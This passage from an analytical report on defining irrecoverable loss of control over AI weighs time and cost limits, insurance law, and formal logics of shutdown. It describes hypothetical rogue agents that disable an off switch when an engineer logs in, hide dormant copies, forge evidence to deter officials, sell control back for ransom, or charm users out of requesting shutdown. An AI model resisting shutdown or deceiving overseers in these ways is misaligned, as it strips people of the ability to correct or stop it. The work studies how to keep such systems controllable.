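T can also reflect how long responders need, which drills can measure. This seems fair to responders, but slow ones could end up being given a longer limit. In the four-response case, a 30-day limit gives the courts time to act, with 16 days to spare. If court-ordered shutdowns came to take 40 days and T stayed at 30, the probability would double from 0.245 to 0.49, making the delay obvious. Raising T to 50 days to accommodate the courts would keep the probability at 0.245 and hide the delay. A limit based on responders' needs should therefore stay fixed when their performance changes.

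The time limit T that best matches the ordinary meaning of "irrecoverable" is the point after which recovery becomes rare. Analysts can find it by estimating, for each possible T, the share of losses lasting longer than T that people later reverse. In the four-response case, if nothing works after the network disconnection, that share is 80% for a 7-day limit, 60% for a 30-day limit and zero for a 90-day limit. Only the 90-day limit fits that meaning, since most of the losses that a 30-day limit classes as irrecoverable are over by day 60. This approach needs a long record of past losses, which nobody has for AI. Until one exists, analysts can calculate these shares from estimated responses, as here, or adopt a convention, such as the twelve months after which some marine insurance policies treat a detained ship as lost.

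In a risk model meant to count irrecoverable losses, T should be based on when recovery becomes rare, and it should never be shorter than the time responders need. *Leaving mission times backstage and taking repair into account in long term scenarios* (Olsson, 2014) describes a similar problem in nuclear models of slow accidents, such as those in spent-fuel pools, where the standard mission time of 24 or 48 hours may be of little use. The analyst must first define the safe end state, which determines the mission time. Similarly, it is hard to choose a sensible T for AI before deciding what counts as a recovered system.

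### Late verdicts and fast harm

With a 90-day limit, assessors using the outcome form may have to wait until day 90 to record an irrecoverable loss. If control seems to return on day 89, the holding period keeps the case open for another month.

The definition can let assessors record a loss of control as soon as no available response could finish within the time limit T, provided they reopen the case if somebody finds a faster one. With a 30-day limit, they could record the loss when the facility shutdowns fail on day 14, because the only remaining response takes until day 60. For decisions that cannot wait until then, assessors can publish the estimated chance of missing the limit beside the official count. In this example, the chance is 0.245 at the alarm, 0.35 once revoking access has failed, and 0.50 once the developer or deployer has failed to shut the agent down on day 2. A government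 might reasonably start preparing for a wide network disconnection at that point.

Statisticians can also use open cases. If a loss of control has lasted 40 days so far, R is more than 40 days, and standard methods for survival data can include the case in the curve before anyone knows how it ends.

Fast harm is a separate problem that a shorter wait for the verdict does not solve. Suppose the agent disables the hospitals' systems on day 1 and the developer shuts it down on day 2. R is two days, so any limit of two days or more classes this as a recovery, whatever happened to the patients. Reactor models avoid this mistake because the length of the outage is an input and core damage is the end state. If the batteries last four hours and the fuel is damaged soon afterwards, restoring power after ten hours does not undo the damage.

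The solution is to count a second event, in which harm reaches a stated level before control returns. This event is R > H, where H is the time at which harm reaches that level. An agent that needs one day to do serious harm has a 0.70 chance of doing it in the four-response case, since only revoking access can work that quickly. Some losses will belong in both counts and some in neither. Shortening T to one day would capture the same cases, but it would reduce "irrecoverable" to meaning "harmful", because many brief losses would also count.

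### Slow recoveries and relapses

If the wide network disconnection were certain to work, everyone would regain control by day 60, but the probability of irrecoverable loss under a 30-day limit would still be 0.245. A 30-day limit therefore counts slow recoveries and permanent losses alike. Climate scientists openly accept the same consequence. In the passage that The World quotes, the IPCC calls most aspects of climate change from carbon dioxide irreversible under its definition because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

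The simplest fix is to publish the probability for a longer limit as well. The 30-day probability is 0.245 in both cases, but the 90-day probability is 0.098 in the original case and zero if the disconnection is certain to work. It also helps to write "not regained within 30 days" wherever a reader might take "irrecoverable" to mean "permanent".

Exempting any loss for which a recovery is already under way would bring back the problem with "no clear path", because a developer could point to an untested plan. An exemption would be safer if it covered only responses that had worked in a drill and expired on the date the response was due to finish.

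People can also regain control and then lose it again. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or restart when people relax containment. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. If people lift containment before neutralising the system, they lose control again.

A holding period catches copies that become active before it ends. But thirty days without activity prove little if the networks stay disconnected throughout, because a dormant copy could not have acted. Days on which emergency measures are in force should not count towards the 30. Power engineers take a similar precaution. Under the glossary that Johnson and Ma use, analysts deciding when a plant's switchyard got its power back should consider whether there were further interruptions.

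Relapses can raise the probability of an irrecoverable loss considerably. In the four-response case, people appear to regain control within 30 days in 75.5% of cases. If one in five of these recoveries fails during the holding period, and nobody can contain the agent again before day 30, the probability of an irrecoverable loss is 0.245 + 0.2 × 0.755, or about 0.40. An analyst who recorded a recovery at the first successful switch-off would report 0.245.

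Some copies may become active again after the holding period, perhaps on day 200. Assessors can then leave the first verdict in place, record the new outbreak under the same event, and start a new clock at the new alarm. An agent that came back every few months could exploit this rule, so a second late return should cancel the earlier recoveries and reinstate the original clock. Assessors should also publish the share of confirmed recoveries that later failed, because a high share means the holding period is too short.

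## Resource limits: control not regained within a stated cost

The 2026 Safety Report's wording, "extremely costly or impossible", implies a resource limit but doesn't give the amount. A resource-bounded definition does. Let C be the total cost of regaining control, counted from the alarm until a recovery has lasted for the whole holding period. The loss of control counts as irrecoverable if C is greater than a stated limit, B. If nobody can regain control at any price, C is infinite, which covers "impossible". "Extremely costly" then means any finite cost above B. The probability of an irrecoverable loss is

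N(B) = P(C > B),

which can only fall or stay level as B rises.

In the four-response case, a limit of $100 million covers revoking access and the shutdown by the developer or deployer, which together cost $11 million. It doesn't cover the court-ordered facility shutdowns, which would bring the total to $311 million. A limit of $1 billion covers those too, but only the $100 billion limit covers the wide network disconnection.

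| Limit B | Last response within the limit | Chance of irrecoverable loss, at the alarm | Chance of recovery left once the facility shutdowns have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Shutdown by developer or deployer | 0.49 | 0 |
| $1 billion | Court-ordered facility shutdowns | 0.245 | 0 |
| $100 billion | Wide network disconnection | 0.098 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the results of the prognosis form on day 14, when three responses have failed and only the network disconnection remains. Under the $1 billion limit, that response is too expensive, so the loss is irrecoverable for any threshold p. Under the $100 billion limit, people still have a 0.60 chance of regaining control, so the loss is not yet irrecoverable if p is 0.05.

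Like T, the cost limit B should be well away from any value at which the result changes sharply. With a limit of $1 billion, the facility shutdowns could cost three times as much as planned and the probability would still be 0.245. With a limit of $400 million, a 30% overrun would double the probability to 0.49.

The three probabilities match those for time limits of 7, 30 and 90 days only because the cheaper responses in this case are also the faster ones. If security firms could remove the agent one machine at a time for $20 million in total, but needed two years, that response would meet the $100 million limit and miss all three time limits. Cutting power to a whole region might end the incident in an hour but cost $40 billion, which would meet the time limits and exceed the cost limit. A definition can set both limits, in which case the tighter one determines the probability. In the four-response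 case with B at $1 billion, the probability is 0.49 when T is 7 days, because the time limit is tighter, and 0.245 when T is 90 days, because the cost limit is tighter.

### A taxonomy built on cost

Gruetzemacher uses the Safety Report's wording to sort losses of control by how people should respond. He first separates losses that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse. Extremely costly ones need a plan for containing the system and then neutralising it. Such a plan is no use against impossible ones, so Gruetzemacher recommends preventing them by hardening infrastructure, for example by giving power plants physical shutdown switches that only people can operate.

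Only the extremely costly cases are divided further, into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against human control. An accidental one has a structural cause. For example, people may depend on AI systems too heavily to agree to switch them off, or many systems may interact too fast for anyone to intervene. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. An adversarial incident is therefore likely to cost more than an accidental one that needs the same measure, because the measure lasts longer.

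Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into classes:

| Class | What it may disrupt | Examples for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Some critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher's classes have no stated costs. Gruetzemacher says the lines between them are grey and represent differences of roughly an order of magnitude in severity. The four-response case suggests that the classes are wider than that, because the court-ordered facility shutdowns and the wide network disconnection both belong in Class 1, but the disconnection costs more than 160 times as much. Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can trivially stop without outside help, yet Gruetzemacher says that incidents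 in every class can be extremely costly to regain control from. A stated cost limit B would determine which Class 0 incidents, if any, qualify as irrecoverable.

The distinction between extremely costly and impossible is still useful, and the curve quantifies it. With B at $1 billion, the 0.245 probability of irrecoverable loss consists of a 0.147 probability that people regain control for more than $1 billion and a 0.098 probability that no response on the list works. Gruetzemacher hopes that investment in resilience will turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. If it did, the 0.098 would shrink and the 0.147 would grow by the same amount. The total would stay at 0.245, so an analyst who published only the figure for $1 billion would report no progress. It is better to also publish the probability that no known response works at any price.

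### Twelve scenarios with prices

Stix and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of losing control of an AI system. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate a cost. For six, they found an existing estimate for the same or a similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation.

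They wanted to place each scenario on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system from doing anything further and stopping the damage it has already set in motion. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

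A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Every tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system hacks into financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | The "billions" stolen in the story | 64 |
| Email assistant makes its users anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Extra medical costs for US adults | 66 |
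| AI systems running the grid cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Value of the undelivered electricity | 84 |
| People shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output in the Great Depression | 90 |
| AI system releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and an earlier estimate | 100 |

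To separate out minor incidents, they borrowed a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The threshold scores 62 out of 100 because the logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.15) is 62% of the logarithm of 550 trillion (14.74). The cost at the top of the scale is nearly 400,000 times higher than the threshold, though a reader could easily take a score of 62 to mean well over halfway to extinction.

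Stix and colleagues call anything below the threshold a deviation. Above it, they distinguish bounded loss of control, which people can contain, possibly at great cost, from strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the four extinction scenarios are strict. Because none falls below the threshold, they infer that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. This is weak evidence about what the term should mean, because people who write about the dangers of AI tend to choose dramatic examples, and the 28 scenarios without enough detail to estimate a cost might have given a different result.

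The more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues did not measure persistence separately. They explain in a note that a separate cost for persistence was too difficult to work out, so they used the same estimate for persistence and severity, which they consider nearly equivalent for these scenarios. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, so all 12 points lie on one diagonal line and the graph shows only how much harm each event does.

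They justify the stand-in by arguing that events that take longer to stop cost more, and they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. That research supports comparing a long blackout with a short one, but not with a theft. An agent that steals $3 billion in an afternoon might be easy to switch off that evening. Another agent might hide on millions of home computers, do almost no damage, and be impossible to remove. It would be highly persistent but not severe, and it would score low on both scales. It also fits none of the three categories, because strict loss of control has to be both permanent and catastrophic.

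A resource-bounded definition depends on the cost of regaining control, and only one of the 12 estimates comes close to measuring it. In the automated-economy scenario, which Stix and colleagues take from Critch and Russell, people have to decide when and how to stop a network of AI-run production. In the best case they succeed, but decades of economic disruption follow. Stix and colleagues put the cost at 15% of a year's world output, or $16.7 trillion, based on the fall during the first three years of the Great Depression. They consider this figure very conservative. Most of it is the cost of the shutdown, so the loss would count as irrecoverable under a limit B of $1 trillion but not under one of $100 trillion.

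Their estimates also show how uncertain such costs are. For a scenario in which an AI system paralyses American hospitals, ports and other infrastructure, they scaled up hurricane damage to the whole country, which gave $1.28 trillion based on Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion based on Hurricane Maria. Assessors may disagree about the cost of a recovery by a factor of 20, even though they can date it to within a few days.

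### The most expensive responses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the US research institute RAND, considers three options for countering a rogue AI system that has already spread around the world. The United States could conceivably carry out each option alone, at short notice and with global reach.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the system runs on. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Even then, the damage to data centres is hard to predict, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. The detonations could also badly damage the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake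 them for an attack and respond in kind.

Vermeer also describes several ways to try to shut down the internet. The largest network companies could withdraw the routing information that directs data to its destination, but many of them are outside the United States. The 12 organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of the system for looking up web addresses, could turn them off. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the US. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could avoid lookups by using numerical addresses. Governments could also disconnect the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables, which would disrupt most traffic, though the rest could find other routes. These methods could at best contain the AI system, and people would still have to eradicate it without the internet to help them coordinate.

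The remaining option is to release other AI software, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. This would do less damage than the other options. Vermeer considers it relatively more likely to work but highly speculative, partly because software capable of defeating the rogue system might itself escape control.

Vermeer gives no dollar costs, but they can be roughly estimated. Stix and colleagues put the world's annual output at $111.3 trillion, or about $300 billion a day. If a global internet shutdown cut output by a third, it would cost about $100 billion a day, or $6 trillion over 60 days. The wide network disconnection in the four-response case costs $50 billion, the same as half a day of such a shutdown, so it has to be far narrower.

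Spending more at this end of the range may achieve very little. Suppose that after the network disconnection fails, people could try a $10 trillion response with a 5% chance of success. Raising B from $100 billion to $100 trillion would then lower the probability of irrecoverable loss only from 0.098 to 0.093. An extreme response can also make later ones less likely to work. Vermeer warns that a nuclear pulse could cripple the computers, communications and power that people would need to fight whatever survived. An analyst who adds such a response to the list should lower the estimated chances of success for all later responses.

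### How marine insurance counts lost ships

Marine insurers have long had to decide whether a ship or cargo in someone else's hands is gone for good. Under the *Loss and Abandonment* part of Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an owner has suffered an "actual total loss" if the property is destroyed or the owner is "irretrievably deprived" of it. If a ship goes missing and no news arrives within a reasonable time, a court may presume that it is lost.

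The Act also recognises a "constructive total loss", which an owner who has lost possession can claim if recovery is unlikely or would cost more than the recovered property would be worth. Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine insurance* explains that other branches of insurance law treat damage as either repairable or not, whereas marine law also allows for a ship that is repairable but not worth repairing. The Safety Report's "extremely costly or impossible" has a similar structure but gives no figure for the cost, while the Act sets B at the value of the property when recovered.

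The "irretrievably deprived" test has proved very hard to satisfy. *Establishing 'Loss of Possession' in Marine Insurance Claims* (2016), a doctoral thesis from Durham University, notes that property was not an actual total loss even after a foreign tribunal had condemned it. The legal database i-law reports a dispute over clothing stock that never came back from a factory, in which the court said it had to apply the test with the "utmost rigour". Uncertainty about where the stock was and whether the owner would get it back was not enough. The owner still won because recovery within a reasonable time was unlikely, which made the stock a constructive total loss.

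A "reasonable time" is as vague as an "extreme" cost until someone names a figure. In the early 1980s the Iran-Iraq war trapped about 70 ships in the Shatt-al-Arab waterway. The ships were intact, and their owners might have got them back whenever the fighting stopped. *The Bamburi*, in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, recounts that the insurers wanted guidance that would cover more than one ship, so Mr Justice Staughton arbitrated the claim for one of them, the Bamburi. He took a reasonable time to be twelve months. Insurers could then apply that figure to the other ships, although nobody could have derived exactly twelve months from the words of the Act.

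A piracy case shows how the law treats property that can be recovered by paying a ransom. Somali pirates seized the Bunga Melati Dua in August 2008 and released it six weeks later, after a ransom was paid, according to 7KBW, a barristers' chambers that took part in the case. The Law Gazette's *Shipping* puts the value of the ship and its cargo at $80 million. About four weeks after the seizure, a company that owned biodiesel on board gave notice that it was abandoning the cargo to its insurer, and it later claimed for a total loss. In *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd (The Bunga Melati Dua)* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the cargo had not been irretrievably lost, even though the shipowner had no duty to pay a ransom and some people might find paying one morally objectionable. The New Law Journal's *Shipping* (2011) explains that a ransom that was small compared with the value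 of the ship and cargo was very likely to recover them. The cargo owner also lost on constructive total loss in the High Court and, according to HFW's *Piracy Update* (2011), did not appeal on that point.

A definition for AI should state whether paying a ransom counts as an available response. A rogue agent might offer to stop in exchange for money or computing power. If paying counts, a loss of control could be "recoverable" only because the agent is willing to sell control back. Insurers have good reason to accept this, since a cargo owner who gets the cargo back has lost little. But a risk analyst wants to know whether people can stop the system, and under a bargain the system decides whether to stop. It is better to exclude payments to the system from the available responses and record them separately.

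Setting B at the value of what people recover also works less well for AI than for ships. The nearest equivalent for AI is the harm that people would avoid by regaining control. Suppose an agent would do $1 million of damage in total and cost $2 million to remove. Under the marine rule, this nuisance would count as an irrecoverable loss of control. An agent that threatened a million lives would count as recoverable even if stopping it cost $1 trillion. The rule is a sensible way to decide whether to pay for a recovery, but a count of dangerous events needs a fixed B.

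### Whose money, and which costs

C should include what the response costs everyone, not only what the named people spend. When a court orders data centres to close, the developer may pay almost nothing while thousands of their customers lose business. If C covered only the developer's spending, the facility shutdowns might fit within a limit of $100 million, and the probability of irrecoverable loss would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 even though nobody had become better able to stop the agent. Compensation that the developer pays to those customers should not count a second time, because it only changes who bears the loss.

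C should exclude the damage that the agent itself does. Otherwise, a $2 billion theft would exceed a $1 billion limit even if one phone call had ended it. Gruetzemacher makes the same separation between the cost of an incident and the cost of the response to it. C should also exclude money spent before the alarm, so that a developer isn't penalised for having installed $2 billion of shutdown equipment that makes recovery easier.

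Emergency measures add to C for as long as they remain in force. Gruetzemacher points out that never lifting them is one sure way to keep a system contained. If the network disconnection cost another $1 billion a day after day 60, the total would pass $100 billion about 50 days later. The cost of containment that nobody dares to relax will therefore eventually exceed any finite B. This seems right, since people still living under it have not got back to normal.

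A response can also do harm that is not financial. A wide network disconnection could kill hospital patients, and the dollar value an assessor assigns to each death can decide the verdict. Stix and colleagues used $50,000 a life, following a 2004 estimate. Suppose the disconnection would cause 6,000 deaths. At $50,000 each, they add $0.3 billion, which brings the total to $50.6 billion and keeps the response within a $100 billion limit. At $10 million each, they add $60 billion, which brings the total to $110 billion. The response then exceeds the limit, and the probability of irrecoverable loss rises from 0.098 to 0.245. To avoid hiding this choice inside a dollar figure, the definition could keep the limit on money and separately exclude any response that would probably kill more than a stated number of people. The same approach would work for other harms that are hard to price, such as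 a month without elections or courts.

B could represent what people have or what they would be willing to spend. Willingness is a poor basis for a count because it can change overnight. If a company's board decided to spend no more than $5 million on an incident, only revoking access would remain, and the probability would be 0.70, although the agent was no harder to stop than before. A limit based on what people have is closer to the idea of ability, but almost no response would cost more than a large state's wealth, and that wealth changes from year to year. The best choice is a fixed sum, in the prices of a stated year, that the named people could raise. The template already accounts for a shortage of funds, because the network disconnection is not available to people who cannot raise $50 billion in time, however high B is.

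An advantage of setting the limit at the US threshold of about $1.4 billion is that government officials chose that figure for other purposes, so nobody can suspect that someone picked it to make AI look safe or dangerous. But it measures harm rather than the cost of recovery, and the same 2011 assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. With that lower threshold, about $140 million after the same inflation adjustment, the probability in the four-response case would be 0.49 instead of 0.245. Publishing results for several limits, such as $100 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, makes the choice of limit matter less.

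### When nobody spends the money

The outcome form is harder to apply to cost than to time, because a 30-day limit always arrives but a $1 billion limit is reached only if people keep spending. Suppose the developer's shutdown fails after $11 million and everyone stops there, perhaps because a government refuses to authorise anything more expensive. Control has not returned and the limit has not been reached, so a definition with only a cost limit never settles whether the loss was irrecoverable. A developer could therefore avoid recording any irrecoverable losses by ending each recovery effort before spending reaches the limit.

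Adding a time limit, T, lets assessors decide the case. If T is 90 days, they would record on day 90 that nobody had regained control within the limits. They could not tell from that record whether the facility shutdowns would have worked, which had a one in two chance in the four-response case.

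## Counterfactual definitions: whether people could regain control if they tried

A counterfactual definition classifies a loss of control by what would happen if people tried to regain control, whether or not they do try. Suppose a rogue agent has been running for a year because no government will order the shutdown that would stop it. This loss of control is irrecoverable under an outcome definition with a 90-day limit, but recoverable under a counterfactual definition because officials could end it whenever they chose.

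In the simplest version, people have control of a system if an attempt to halt it would succeed, and a loss of control is irrecoverable if the attempt would fail. Philosophers have long explained human abilities in a similar way. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. On this account, a woman sitting on a beach can swim if she would swim on trying, whether or not she ever tries. The simple test also seems to settle the cases that a cost limit leaves open, where everyone gives up before spending the money.

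### A switch that fails when someone reaches for it

An agent might leave its off switch alone until an engineer logs in at the control console to use it, then disable the switch and restore it once the engineer has gone. An inspector who checked the wiring at any other time would find nothing wrong.

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described an electrical device, the electro-fink, that behaves in much the same way. In one version, which Hájek retells in *Minkish dispositions*, the device cuts the current in a live wire whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live while nobody touches it, but touching it never produces a current. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) adds that the device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it.

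Martin and Lewis think such cases refute the idea that a thing's dispositions are simply facts about what it would do, because the wire is live yet would not conduct if touched. Someone counting losses of control cares less about whether the switch is "live" than about whether using it would stop the agent. It would not, so the simple test seems to give the right answer here.

The agent reacts to the login, which happens before anyone presses the switch. Philosophers often evaluate a supposition such as "if someone had pressed the switch at noon" by keeping everything before noon as it actually was. Lewis notes that this leaves out the events that would have led up to the press. Here it leaves out the login, so the agent has nothing to react to and the switch works. Under the simple test, people then count as having control that nobody can exercise, because a real engineer has to log in before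 pressing the switch.

Lewis's own repair makes matters worse for this purpose. On his account, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough. The off switch passes, because its wiring would halt the agent if the wiring stayed intact. Lewis wanted to describe what a thing is like in itself, so he counts a glass as fragile even if a sorcerer has resolved to toughen it by magic the moment anything strikes it, since it is identical to other fragile glasses from the same production line.

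Hájek agrees that the glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would stop it from breaking. He recommends describing the environment as part of the stimulus. For example, a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, but an identical match in a vacuum is not. Lewis's account suits an engineer who has to certify the switch as a component, but anyone counting cases of lost control has to include the agent in the environment.

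Under the repaired test, then, people have control if the system would halt if they began trying to halt it now, using the best means available, with the system free to react from their first preparations onwards. The hypothetical runs from the start of the attempt until it succeeds or fails.

### What counts as trying

Some people cannot even try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. This person would take a red sweet if they chose to, so according to the conditional analysis they are able to take one. But they can't bring themselves to choose to, so they are in fact unable to take one.

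An agent could put officials in a similar position if, whenever they considered shutting it down, it sent them forged evidence that a shutdown would kill thousands of people. A shutdown order would still work, but the officials would never give one. In Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment, which is an even closer parallel, an intervener monitors a person and alters their brain if they are about to make a choice the intervener doesn't want. Most philosophers who discuss the case think this person could not have chosen otherwise.

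One way to handle such cases is to assume that people are willing at the outset and to count any change of mind the system causes as a failed attempt. The officials then count as unable to stop the agent if they back out because of the forged evidence, but as able and unwilling if they would have refused anyway because of the cost to business.

The test also has to distinguish having a skill from being in a position to use it. A tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, keeps a general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, a ministry with a well-trained shutdown team but no legal power to enter data centres has the general ability to shut a system down but lacks the specific one. Randolph Clarke, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that if something beyond my control would stop me whenever I tried to act, acting is not up to me, even if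 I keep the skill. A definition of control needs the specific ability, so the template includes only responses that people can carry out at time t.

The word "would" is also a problem when success depends on chance. In Hájek's example, a glass has a 90% chance of breaking if struck, but it is false that it would break, because it might survive. If "would halt" meant "would certainly halt", people would control almost nothing. A single result is also poor evidence of ability, because a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt and a poor darts player may hit the bullseye once. Romy Jaster's account of ability, which the encyclopedia also covers, requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. The threshold p has the same role in the template.

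With these changes, control is irrecoverable at time t if an attempt starting at t, using the best available response and allowing for the system's reactions, would have a probability below p of restoring the named function within time T and cost B. Both T and B are measured from the start of this hypothetical attempt. If T were measured from the alarm, any loss that nobody tried to reverse would automatically count as irrecoverable once T ran out.

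### Strategies that guarantee a halt

The repaired test relies on predicting how the system would react, so a stricter test requires a plan that works however it reacts. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a formal logic that can express this requirement exactly.

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a system's state changes over time. Older versions can express that a system halts on every possible course of events, or on at least one. The first condition is too strong for control because it requires the system to halt even if nobody tries to stop it, and the second is too weak because it could be met by a system that halts only if it cooperates.

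ATL adds an operator for what a group can bring about. The formula

⟨⟨people⟩⟩ F halted

means that the named people have strategies which guarantee that the system eventually (F) halts, no matter what anyone else does. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes this as the group's power to enforce an outcome. A strategy, as *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking* (2020) defines it, is a conditional plan for every situation that could arise, so it can include an answer to each of the system's reactions. "Anyone else" includes courts and cloud providers unless the definition names them, so adding one of them to the group can make a false formula true.

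The formula for a lasting halt is ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ F G halted, where G means "always from then on". Basic ATL allows only one temporal operator after each group, so this formula belongs to a richer version called ATL*.

Timed ATL adds a deadline. Using the operator that *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) describes, with time in days, an analyst can write

⟨⟨people⟩⟩ (no serious harm) U≤30 contained.

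This means that people can ensure that the system is contained within 30 days and that no serious harm occurs until it is contained (U). A time limit alone would not rule out serious harm before containment.

Resource-bounded versions give each move a cost and require a strategy whose total cost stays within a budget. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, studies a related logic in which a group must reach its goal while keeping long-run averages above set thresholds. A one-off payment of $50 billion does not change an average over an unlimited future, so this logic suits the running cost of emergency measures better than a limit on the total cost of recovery.

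Najib also shows that checking the goal and the threshold separately is not enough in general, because a single strategy has to satisfy both. The same applies to limits on time and cost. If the only options were the two from the discussion of cost limits, a removal that takes two years and costs $20 million and a power cut that takes one hour and costs $40 billion, people could meet a 30-day limit or a $1 billion limit, but not both.

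Requiring a guaranteed strategy is too strict for counting irrecoverable losses. No response in the four-response case is certain to work, so people have no guaranteed strategy even at the moment of the alarm, and every such loss would count as irrecoverable from the start. Probabilistic versions of the logic require only a minimum probability of success, which makes them similar to the template. The strict version is more useful to engineers designing a shutdown system, because they can learn from each failure of the guarantee which reaction their design could not withstand.

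### A game with two sites

In a small game, whether people can regain control depends heavily on who can observe whom. An agent can run at site A or site B. People can cut the power at either site, but not at both, because nearby hospitals need one of them. If they cut the power where the agent is running, the agent halts permanently.

| | Agent runs at A | Agent runs at B |
|---|---|---|
| People cut power at A | Halted | Still running |
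| People cut power at B | Still running | Halted |

If people can see where the agent is and it cannot move in time, cutting the power at that site always works. If both sides choose at the same moment, neither can guarantee the result, but people who choose a site by coin toss succeed half the time. If the agent can see which site they have chosen and move before the power goes off, they never succeed.

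The switch that fails when someone reaches for it is an example of this last version of the game, although an inspector could easily mistake it for the first. The agent is running at A, the power switch at A works, and cutting the power there without warning would halt the agent. The inspector would find that the agent always escapes only by following a real attempt through, including the agent's reaction.

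The game with simultaneous choices also shows the difference between a guarantee and a good chance. If people can try again every day with a fresh coin toss that the agent cannot predict, the chance that they fail five days in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. They therefore have control under almost any reasonable threshold p, but they have no guaranteed strategy, because the agent might happen to be at the other site every time.

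Now suppose the agent doesn't move but nobody knows where it is. A winning strategy exists in the sense that one of the two switches would halt the agent, but people can't tell which. In *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking*, players have perfect information, so a strategy can depend on facts that real people might not know. Under the imperfect-information rules in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010), a group's strategy must succeed on every history the group can't tell apart from the actual one. "Cut the power at A" fails this requirement because, as far as anyone knows, the agent may be at B.

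A definition of control should follow the stricter rule, under which people can do something only if they can do it on request. Otherwise people would control any system with a secret six-digit shutdown code, since somebody could happen to guess the right digits. Anthony Kenny used a pack of cards to make a similar point about ability. Someone picking a card face down can pick one that is either red or black, but cannot pick a red one on request.

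A strategy can include searching for the missing information if the limits leave enough time. If each try takes ten minutes, people could test 4,320 codes in 30 days. With a million possible codes, they would have a 0.4% chance of stopping the system, so the loss is irrecoverable if p is 0.05. If someone then found the code, the loss would become recoverable even though the system had not changed.

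### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally model shutdown using causal models instead of games. Their example is a chatbot that developers have trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot first acts in ways that may influence the user. The user then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the chatbot decides how to respond. The model records whether the chatbot and any subagents it has created have shut down, and how good the result is for the user, with zero as neutral.

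Their condition for obedience is

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

In Carey and Everitt's notation, H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means the system has shut down. The "do" means we suppose the request is made, regardless of what would normally cause or prevent it. They contrast this with a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which requires only that the system never ignores a request people actually make. A chatbot that charms every user out of asking would meet the weaker condition without ever shutting down. An analyst who looks only at actual requests would have no evidence against the chatbot.

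The full condition also has a gap if H stands for pressing a button. Supposing that the button is pressed does not add the login that would have come first, so a system that reacts to logins could still pass if the model assigns logins zero probability. Defining H as the decision to begin a shutdown avoids this, because the system's response then comes after H and the test accounts for it.

Obedience alone doesn't protect people who fail to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt add vigilance, which means that people request shutdown whenever they would expect to be worse off if the system kept running. A system ensures vigilance if it never leaves people in a state where they would fail to do so. The third condition, caution, requires that shutting the system down not leave people worse off than neutral on average. Without it, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey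 and Everitt call a system that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and prove that its expected effect on the user is never worse than neutral.

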